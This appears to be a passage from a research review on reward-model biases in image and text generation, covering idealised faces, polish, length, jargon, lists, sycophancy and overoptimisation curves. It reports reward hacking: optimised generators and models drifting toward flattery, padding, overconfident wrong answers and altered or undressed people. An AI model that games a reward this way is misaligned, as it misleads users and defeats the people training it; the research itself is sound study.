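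Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that editing a picture for attractiveness may change other things about it too. A correlation also can't show whether the score keeps rising as the edit gets stronger. Suppose a score depends only on the strength of the edit, peaks at 0.1, just past the original face, and falls equally on both sides of the peak. Its correlation with the edit across strengths from −0.5 to 0.5 would still be 0.61, close to PickScore's 0.64, because the score rises over most of that range.

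### Real photographs

Unedited photographs avoid the side effects of editing. For these, the researchers focused on HPSv3, the only one of the five reward models trained partly on real photographs. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with beauty ratings from 1 to 5 in one collection of faces, and the same correlation with the labels in CelebA-HQ, which mark each face as attractive or not. Attractiveness would therefore account for about 12% of the variation in scores (0.35 squared).

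The researchers also fitted a regression that predicts HPSv3's score from all the labelled attributes in CelebA-HQ, and gradually raised a penalty that forces weaker predictors out. Attractiveness stayed in until the penalty reached 0.63, whereas the next strongest predictor, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. The photographs may still differ in ways that no label records. For instance, attractive celebrities might more often sit for good photographers.

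The link was weaker still in pictures from ordinary prompts. The researchers generated 50,000 faces with five generators and estimated their attractiveness with a separate network. These estimates correlated with the scores of PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS at between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the generator and the reward model. This is consistent with the stronger results from the edited faces, because the researchers deliberately changed one attribute in those, while ordinary pictures vary in many ways that affect a score.

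These results suggest that reward models learned much of this preference from their raters. People showed it when they ranked real photographs, and CLIP did not show it until developers trained it on people's choices. The study doesn't show whether reward models favour attractiveness *more* than people do, because it did not test both on the same pairs of faces. It also doesn't identify a level of attractiveness beyond which people object. The participants saw only portraits in the style of CelebA-HQ, and nobody rated the edited faces.

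### Asking for an unattractive face

A prompt can also state the preferred level explicitly. Someone who types "a photo of an unattractive face" presumably wants one. Mannering and colleagues gave this prompt to three generators that turn random noise into a picture. They then used a method called ReNO to raise the pictures' HPSv2.1 scores. ReNO adjusts the noise in small steps and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

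After 20 steps, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α had risen from 0.15 to 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1. With SDXL-Turbo it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward a match with the prompt, so the faces should have stayed unattractive. The researchers measured attractiveness with a network they trained on human judgements of real photographs. It agreed with CelebA's labels for 81% of the faces held back for testing, so it can misjudge a single face, but such errors are unlikely to explain average differences as large as PixArt-α's.

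In a smaller test with PixArt-α, the researchers ran ReNO for 50 steps with prompts for an unattractive face, an attractive face and just a face. Attractiveness rose with all three prompts. Most faces kept their apparent gender, but 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed in apparent age looked younger.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 to score higher on HPSv2.1, and a smaller, faces-only generator to score higher on PickScore. They sampled 5,000 pictures after each of three rounds of training. In both generators, attractiveness tended to rise as training went on, and the faces became younger and more often female. The smaller generator also turned many non-white faces white. Attractiveness varied less after training, although this may be partly because the averages were approaching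 the top of the scale.

These experiments show that the reward models' preference is strong enough to change what a generator produces and to override an explicit request. They don't show whether people would make the same mistake. A Pick-a-Pic rater might well choose an attractive face whatever the prompt, and a reward model that learned from such choices would predict the rater correctly while favouring images that don't match what the user asked for.

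### Is ImageReward an exception?

Of the five reward models, ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness, and the link disappeared when the captions were detailed. Mannering and colleagues suggest this may be because the raters who supplied its comparisons wrote text descriptions and gave numerical quality ratings before ranking the pictures, and because their instructions did not mention personal taste. Attractiveness had a weaker effect under the fidelity instruction, which offers some support for this explanation.

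But ImageReward differs from the others in its starting network and training data as well as its instructions. Its developers started from BLIP, a different image-text network, and trained it on about 137,000 comparisons, whereas PickScore was trained on over 500,000 synthetic images, according to *Follow-Your-Preference*. To isolate the effect of the instructions' wording, someone would have to collect comparisons of the same pictures under both instructions and train the same network on each set.

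ImageReward can also change faces considerably. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ReNO with several reward models and generators to check how the people in the pictures changed. When the prompt did not mention race, raising the ImageReward or HPS score turned more than 80% of the images of Black people into images that a classifier labelled as White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images labelled female into ones labelled male. In the tests by Mannering and colleagues, HPSv2.1 mostly pushed faces the other way.

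PickScore instead raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The pictures also showed more skin. In some, the subjects gradually lost their clothes, even though the prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a person holding a phone.

Some of this is probably not idealisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored pictures of women and men in various jobs, and found that the scores correlated with the actual share of women in each job. They conclude that reward models give higher scores to pictures that match common patterns. Such a preference would favour the picture most typical of a prompt, which isn't always the most flattering one. For a prompt of just "a face", the two may be hard to separate, because a network's training pictures may contain a much higher proportion of attractive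 faces than a street does.

### Pictures that should look unpolished

Similar conflicts arise when a user wants a grainy, blurred or badly lit picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested what happens when the prompt asks for such effects. They first used AI models to find and filter suitable photographs from AVA, a dataset drawn from professional photography sites, where motion blur or grain is usually a deliberate choice. The models also wrote two captions for each of the 2,928 remaining photographs, one describing content and style and the other only content.

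A generator then made a clean picture from the caption with the style description removed. HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean picture against the full caption, which included the rough style. The photograph should have scored higher because only it had that style, but the clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was around 8 points for deliberate blur and extreme exposure, and 13.2 for "Analog Degradation".

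The pictures in each pair differ in composition as well as polish, and one is a photograph while the other is generated. A large score gap remained even when the unpolished pictures also came from generators, such as Google's Nano Banana. The test didn't measure which picture people liked better, so it can't show that HPSv3 mispredicts their taste. But if the prompt determines how much polish the user wants, HPSv3 gives the higher score to a picture with far more than that.

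A reward model may simply fail to understand a complicated request for ugliness, so Guo and colleagues checked this with pairs of generated pictures. They had a language model add faults, such as poor lighting, to 300 ordinary captions. Several image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version. A large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with human ratings, decided which picture fitted the altered caption better.

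HPSv3 gave the higher score to the better-fitting picture in only 38% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. HPSv2.1 did so in 57%, MPS in 71%, ImageReward in 76% and PickScore in 85%. CLIP reached 91% and BLIP 96.5%, although both are older networks that developers used as starting points for several of these reward models. A lack of understanding therefore can't be the main explanation for the reward models' lower scores. However, the better-fitting picture was usually the unpolished one, so a model that favoured unpolished pictures would also have done well on this test.

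PickScore did nearly as well as CLIP here, even though its scores were linked to attractive faces almost as strongly as HPSv2.1's were. So a reward model can favour idealised faces without strongly favouring polished images in general.

The results were similar for facial expressions. The researchers generated happy faces with Nano Banana and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. They then scored the pictures against prompts for the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the correct face higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

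At least one generator trained on such scores had the same fault. DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux trained on scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP, usually produced happy faces on request but often produced neutral or cheerful ones when the prompt asked for anger or sadness. In about 64% of the tests with unpolished prompts, the picture it made from the altered caption fitted that caption no better than the picture it made from the original caption. Flux Krea, which its developers aligned with their own taste to avoid an "AI feel", followed such prompts better than any other version of Flux in the study. Training on preferences therefore doesn't always produce this fault, and it may matter whose preferences developers use.

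How HPSv3's developers chose their data may help explain its results. According to Guo and colleagues, annotators qualified only if they agreed with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes pairs on which people disagree. Some of these would include a picture that a minority loves. In others, the two pictures might fall just on either side of the preferred level of idealisation, so that people are nearly indifferent between them. Such pairs could have shown the reward model where liking levels off.

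### Real pictures against generated ones

If reward models favour idealised pictures, they might also score generated pictures above real ones. Guo and colleagues used HPSv3 to score about 10,000 paintings from an art dataset. The average was 5.86, which would have put real paintings tenth of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard, below most modern generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, whereas polished AI pictures often reach 10 to 15. The low scores probably don't come from inaccurate captions, because BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly. But they may partly reflect unfamiliarity, since paintings are unlike most of what these reward models learned from.

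Portraits make a closer comparison, because a generator can produce its own version of a photograph from a caption. *PortraitGen* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which several established reward models scored a generated portrait with badly distorted hands above the real one. It doesn't report how often this happens, so the examples show only that the error is possible. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from tests of widely used reward models that they share a failure to penalise distorted structures. A reward model with this failure could score a generated picture above a photograph without preferring idealised pictures, because the photograph's correct hands would not raise its score.

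Li and colleagues also trained a reward model to penalise artificial-looking portraits and oily skin. They paired about 10,000 photographs with three generated versions each, and always labelled the generated version as the more artificial one. On new pairs, the reward model identified the artificial portrait 96% of the time, whereas the same network before training was right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. This shows that a network can learn to tell the two kinds of portrait apart. But the labels depend only on where a picture came from, so the network may have relied on any trace that generators leave, including traces that no viewer would notice or mind.

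Another result in the same study points the other way. The researchers trained a generator towards photorealistic portraits, using their new reward model, another reward model and real photographs. PickScore gave the new generator's portraits the highest average score of the nine generators compared, 22.77, against 22.66 for the original generator. If PickScore strongly favoured an idealised look, the score should have fallen. The difference is small, and the training may have improved other things that PickScore rewards, but the result suggests that PickScore does not strongly penalise more realistic portraits.

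### Saturation, detail and skin

The evidence on saturated colours and fine detail is mixed, and much of it comes from inspecting the output of trained generators. *Follow-Your-Preference* used reward models to train two generators that fill in missing parts of a picture. For each masked picture, the researchers generated 16 versions and trained the generator to prefer the highest-scoring version over the lowest-scoring one. They then compared samples from the trained generators by eye.

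The reward model HPSv2 tends to favour vivid, detailed pictures, and its effect depended on the generator. BrushNet already produced vibrant pictures, and after training with HPSv2 they were too bright and too detailed, with unnatural colours. FLUX.1 Fill produced plainer pictures, and training with HPSv2 made them more pleasing. PickScore, which tends to favour dimmer and simpler pictures, suited BrushNet better.

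This is what we would expect if HPSv2's score keeps rising with colour past the preferred level. Adding colour would then improve a picture that starts below that level and make worse one that starts at or above it. Ratings by GPT-4, which served as a judge, fit this explanation. On one of the study's two benchmarks, BrushNet scored 79.9 after training with HPSv2 and 82.7 with PickScore, while FLUX.1 Fill scored 84.7 with HPSv2 and 84.2 with PickScore. However, the two FLUX.1 Fill scores are close, and training with either reward model still raised BrushNet above its original 79.4. The researchers also did not vary the colour or detail of a single picture while holding everything else fixed.

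*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes training another generator to produce pictures in particular colours, such as red or blue. The researchers multiplied each colour score by the picture's PickScore to discourage low-quality, over-saturated results. They did not test whether PickScore itself caused the improvement, but their choice would make little sense if PickScore strongly favoured saturated colours.

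Smooth skin is the least certain case. Li and colleagues say that reward training often over-saturates colours and leaves faults such as oily skin in place. In their comparisons, oily skin appeared in portraits from DanceGRPO, a method that trains against HPSv2.1 and CLIP, but also in those from the original FLUX.1-dev before that training. The reward models may therefore not favour oily skin, and training may just have failed to remove a flaw the generator already had.

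## Do text reward models favour overdone answers?

The face studies did not have people and reward models judge the same pairs. This is easier to arrange with text, because a language model can make each pair by rewriting an answer to be longer or more technical. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five attributes common in chatbots' writing.

### Five ways to overdo an answer

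The attributes were length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each attribute, the researchers built counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer meant to differ only in that attribute. One example answers a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain version reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the version with more jargon, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis".

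The language model GPT-4o wrote all the answers. It made each pair by rewriting twice, first to add the attribute and then to remove it, so both versions carry traces of its editing.

The researchers used 100 questions for each attribute. For length, structure and jargon, they took one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. For agreement, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 questions that people had written about research on language technology, and generated 22 more.

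Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the attributes, the judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, who had to justify each choice in writing. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those themselves. They may have recognised which version was the vague one, and they already considered it a clear flaw to prefer vague answers to scientific questions.

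The researchers then ran the pairs through four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights, all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons. They also tested three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judges. A judge reads both answers and names the better one, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately.

### Skew and miscalibration

Let y be the plain version in a pair and y′ the version with more of the attribute. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model scores y′ higher than y, and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if the human majority prefers y′, and 0 otherwise. With N pairs,

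skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

human skew = (1/N) Σ hᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is thus the share of pairs in which the version with more of the attribute wins, and miscalibration is the share on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. Here are ten invented pairs for jargon:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses jargon (m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
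| People choose jargon (h) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model's skew is 60%, the human skew is 30% and the miscalibration is 50%. Suppose another reward model chooses jargon only in pairs 8, 9 and 10. Its skew is 30%, the same as people's, but it disagrees with them on six of the ten pairs. A reward model can therefore choose jargon as often as people do, but in different pairs.

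Both measures count winners and ignore margins, so a score difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 3.

### Where reward models outrun people

Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. How often each side chose the version with more of the attribute varied widely:

| Attribute | Reward models | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same |
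| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with the user | slightly below people | about 50% |

The reward models chose vague, long and jargon-heavy answers more often than people did. They usually chose the longer answer, while people usually chose the shorter one. They chose jargon in slightly under half of the pairs, so they had no overall preference for it, but they still chose it more than twice as often as people did.

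The reward models' choices roughly matched people's on list structure and agreement with the user. Both the models and people nearly always chose the answer with a list. Any harm from too many lists would in this case come from people's own preferences, at least when they compare two short answers side by side.

The vagueness result may partly reflect the same preference for lists. In the only full example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a list of eight labelled points and the specific answer is continuous prose.

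Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, 40.6% for agreement and about 15% for structure. Even unrelated choices would match on some pairs by chance, so these figures should be compared with a baseline. If the reward models' choices on jargon were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 of the pairs, or about 49%. The actual figure is slightly higher, so the reward models' choices didn't help predict which jargon-filled answers people would accept. For structure, the same calculation gives about 19%, not far above the actual 15%. The good result on structure therefore comes mostly from both sides choosing lists almost every time, and doesn't show that reward models can tell when prose would be better.

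The human majority is also an unreliable standard for some attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3. Three raters choosing at random would be unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and score 75%. The actual raters reached 85.7% for vagueness and 80.7% for structure, but only 74.1% for agreement with the user and 71.9% for length. So on any single pair testing length or agreement, three different raters might easily have produced the opposite majority, and even a perfect model of average taste would often have disagreed with the majority. The skews are more reliable because they average over the whole set. With 89 usable pairs for length, chance typically moves the human figure by about five points, far less than the gap between 33.7% and 60.1%.

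The language models used as judges erred differently from the reward models, so replacing a reward model with one of them would have introduced other excesses. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness, but they also chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

### What two versions can't show

None of these results shows which level people like best. In the earlier example, where people like level 6 best, comparing levels 3 and 5 can't reveal the error in a reward model whose score rises without limit, because people choose 5 too. Comparing levels 5 and 9 does reveal it, because people choose 5 and the reward model scores 9 higher, but from people's choice we can infer only that their preferred level is below 7.

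People and reward models may show similar skews towards agreement with the user because the test answers were only mildly more agreeable. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to make answers more agreeable but "to not be over the top", so their test provides little evidence about heavy flattery, where people's preferences and a reward model's scores could differ.

The preferred level also depends on the reader. The jargon instruction specified terms that would suit a "technically proficient audience", but the raters were members of the public answering everyday questions. Engineers might have accepted more of the jargon. A reward model receives only the question and the answer, so it can't easily adjust its score to the reader.

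### How much of this comes from the training data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences by measuring the attributes in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training set. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

They also calculated how the difference in an attribute between two answers correlates with which one is chosen. On the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation over the five attributes was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. Reward models thus tended to choose the answer with more of an attribute, while people had a slight tendency to choose the one with less. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data.

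Another possible reading of the jargon figures is that the reward models learned to treat jargon as a sign of expertise. The raters behind the training data chose the jargon-filled answer 54.4% of the time, the reward models 47.5% and the test participants 20.9%. The reward models were therefore closer to the raters than to the participants, and they favoured jargon less than their training data did. In ordinary pairs, raters may choose an answer with technical terms because it is also more expert or more precise, but the jargon in the counterfactual pairs adds nothing. A reward model that relied on jargon would be right often enough in training and wrong in the test. Rewarding a white border because it happens to appear on good photographs is the same kind of error.

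Bharadwaj and colleagues offer another explanation for the change in human choices. Jargon stands out more when it is the only difference between two answers, so the test participants may have reacted to it more strongly.

When people like an attribute, a reward model's skew can also exceed the human skew without any amplification. Suppose that in every pair, 65.5% of people would choose the list. A correct Bradley–Terry model would score the list version higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, every time. Its skew would be 100%, but a majority of three raters would choose the list in only about 73% of pairs. This can't explain the length results, because most people chose the shorter version and the reward models usually scored the longer one higher.

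### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found similar preferences for formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They first compared winning and losing answers in existing datasets. In about 50,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the winners and 4.5% of the losers contained bold text. Among answers that GPT-4 judged, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Longer answers and answers with lists also won more often with both kinds of judge. The gaps were usually larger for GPT-4, but it judged different answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

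On Chatbot Arena, the answers visitors preferred averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected averaged 160. Participants in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* mostly chose the shorter version, but the longer versions there were rewrites that weren't meant to say anything new, whereas a longer answer on Chatbot Arena usually has more in it. The difference may be that people like additional content but dislike padding, and a reward model trained on ordinary votes could easily confuse the two.

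Zhang and colleagues then made 200 pairs for each formatting pattern by taking answers that had the pattern and removing it. A Bradley–Terry reward model called FsfairX chose the bold version in 95.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 68.5%, but the version with emojis in only 15%. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, chose the version with emojis in 87% of pairs. These models therefore do not consistently favour more decoration.

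The researchers treat a 50% win rate as correct for every pattern. This assumes that people don't care about formatting, and nobody rated these pairs to check. People seem to like lists, judging by the participants' choices in the study of the five attributes, so a win rate of 68.5% for lists might be too low.

A reward model can learn to favour lists or bold text from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing a list from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the list version higher in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without it. The win rate of lists rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, roughly a hundred pairs at most, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, the same 0.7% share raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%.

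The added pairs had an unusually strong effect because the rest of the data contained no lists to contradict them, and the list was the only difference between the winning and losing answers. A hundred such pairs would probably matter less in an ordinary dataset, where losing answers also contain lists. The experiment still illustrates the problem of missing examples well. The reward model learned that a list is better than no list, but its training data included no answer that lost because it had too many lists.

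Even when the training comparisons contained no bold text, the reward model chose answers with bold text slightly more than half the time. Some of this preference may come from the language model underlying the reward model.

### Which features raise the score?

Editing is not the only way to find out what a reward model responds to. One can also label the features of many existing answers and fit a regression that predicts the score from the labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had published for training helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities the reward model was supposed to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were ones it might pick up by accident. The regression has the form

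r(t) = α + β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + ε

where t is a text, each x is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if not, α is a constant for the pair and ε is the error. Each β estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when all the other labelled features stay the same.

The researchers compared a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant with an earlier version that had not been trained on Anthropic's data. After that training, the effect of harmlessness on the reward score rose from −0.85 to +2.09 points, while the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Eloquence still had a noticeable effect on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, but training on comparisons had reduced this unwanted influence, so such training doesn't always make a reward model more dependent on style.

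The reward model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs, although it had been trained on them. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in only 34% of cases, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with it. The human labels may be noisy where both versions disagreed with them, or the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may share a preference that people don't have.

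Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model agreed with people on 71% of these pairs after the rewrite, down from 74%. Of the labelled changes, only those in positivity had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13%.

A regression like this can show that a reward model scores positive answers higher, but not that the score rises too far, because each feature is either present or absent. The researchers also did not fit a matching regression to people's choices, so the coefficients alone don't show whether the reward model gives eloquence more or less weight than people do.

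Christian and colleagues scored every single-token answer, which provides a finer scale. They matched the tokens with a word list that rates emotional tone from −5 to 5. For the "greatest thing ever" question, most reward models' scores rose faster with tone among positive words than among negative ones. The scores showed no sign of levelling off as words became more positive, but the question asks for a superlative, so people may well want the strongest word. Capital letters gave mixed results. In one reward model, "LOVE" scored higher than "Love" and "love", but "freedom" scored higher than "Freedom".

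To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million votes from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They asked each reward model to score about 7,500 of the same items as candidates for the greatest thing ever. The rank correlation with people averaged 0.29, so a reward model and people put a random pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time. Two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time.

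People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Most of the models' other top-ranked items were also feelings, such as hope and happiness, although one model ranked "Sports bra" first. A shared tendency to score warm words highly could lead to overly sentimental answers. However, the website's visitors saw pictures and answered a differently worded question, and they were probably not typical of the public. The comparison is also weak evidence of exaggeration because it is between different things rather than different degrees of the same attribute.

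### Tests on newer models

Developers have known for years that reward models tend to favour longer answers, but some recent models seem to have the opposite fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they used a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). Padding the correct answer made an older reward model more likely to score it above the wrong one, but made several of the newer models less likely to do so. The developers of those newer models had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

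Results from ordinary conversations are different. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred the shorter one. Five reward models agreed with the human choice in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. The model that agreed in 23% belongs to the same Skywork series as some of the models that Fein and colleagues tested.

Part of this poor result comes from selecting pairs by their outcome. Many of the votes were probably close, and another visitor might have chosen the longer answer. But if selection were the only cause, the reward models should have scored nearer 50%. The results probably conflict because the newer models have learned to recognise padding in a maths solution, where the right answer is short and checkable, but still overrate long answers to open questions. Researchers also dispute how much of the apparent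 preference for long answers is due to length itself.

Reward models' preference for confident wording is a more consistent problem. Fein and colleagues compared plain answers with the same answers preceded by a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

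To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A Skywork model with 8 billion weights did best, the older one did worst, and a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI was almost as bad, at 58%. This test is stricter than the one in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because agreeing here means accepting a mistake. However, both tests by Fein and colleagues compare scores with the truth rather than with what people like. People may also prefer a confident answer, or one that agrees with them, when they don't know it is wrong.

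These attributes are hard to separate in natural answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) names agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the attributes most likely to be linked with length. Some preferences are also too specific for a general list of attributes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search through 50 pairs of answers for patterns that raise the scores given by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The six candidate patterns included redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and the use of numbers to express uncertainty. The same model had the lowest result on Liu and colleagues' pairs, 20%, which is consistent with a preference for elaboration.

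Recent language models used as judges vary as much as reward models do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured their preference for deliberately lengthened answers, where 0 means no preference and a positive score means a preference for the longer answer. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 penalised filler but still preferred complete answers to ones that the researchers had cut short, so they were not simply choosing the shorter text.

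In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), by contrast, all 21 judges, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had a verbosity bias below 0.011. That test used answers from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions, and may have measured bias on a different scale. A judge with near-zero bias on one set of answers may still favour padding in another.

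## What happens to outputs that are selected or trained to score well?

A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring outputs, or trains a generator to produce more of them, gets more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including anything it overrates. Researchers first measured the resulting loss of quality in language model outputs.

### The score rises while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, because the experiments needed far more judgements than the researchers could afford to buy from people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion weights, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of these labels. They then either selected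 a language model's answers that scored well on a smaller reward model or trained the language model to produce such answers, and checked how the gold model scored the same answers.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the original ones. The formulas that fitted the gold scores best were

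best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the improvement in the gold score over the original outputs. The researchers fitted the constants α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the improvement fades and reverses.

In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to drawing about 147 outputs and keeping the best.

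| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Improvement in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, drawing 16 outputs gives 90% of the possible improvement, and drawing 60,000 is hardly better than drawing 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000.

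The formula for reinforcement learning peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce a similar rise and fall, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have optimized for the score.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons both raised gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. In his textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert says instead that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence.

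Independent, normally distributed errors in the small reward model can't explain the decline, because selection would still improve quality despite them, as in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to outputs that lie outside the small model's training data. They give the hypothetical example of training data in which longer answers are always better, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. This is the explanation by missing examples, but the study did not track answer length. The researchers only mention seeing optimised models give very long answers in other experiments.

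The experiment also treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out faults in human choices that would affect a real reward model, such as a preference for the more striking of two options. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues that used real human comparisons. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against the first reward model. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This suggests that the language model had begun to benefit from errors specific to the first reward model, though the test can't detect anything that both reward models overrated.

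### Falling quality doesn't show exaggeration

A curve of this kind shows that outputs got worse, but not how they changed. In the earlier example, where people's liking for a picture is −(z − 6)² and z is the amount of detail, pictures at z = 3 and z = 9 both have a liking of −9, so a generator that drifted to either level would produce the same drop in quality. A generator that stayed at z = 6 but began drawing hands with six fingers might also produce that drop. To show exaggeration, a researcher has to measure the attribute itself during training and check whether it has passed the level people like.

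*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements were used to measure quality. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to their starting point, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length, which is the easiest attribute to track. A model with little room to change seems to rely more on the simplest pattern that separates preferred outputs from rejected ones.

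The researchers also tried correcting for length during training. Quality still declined, and the correction may have made the decline worse, so excessive length was probably not the main cause.

### Pictures that drift during training

Some of the first generators trained on reward scores overdid detail. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion v2 to score well on ImageReward, using five methods and 1.5 million prompts. Two of the methods, ReFL and DRaFT, calculate how each small change to a picture would change its score and adjust the generator accordingly. The team's own method used reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores of finished pictures.

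ReFL raised the average ImageReward score from 0.17 to 1.29, more than any other method, but came fourth of the five in human preference. The researchers' own method, which raised the score only to 0.85, came first in human preference. They report that generators trained with ReFL and DRaFT often produced over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise.

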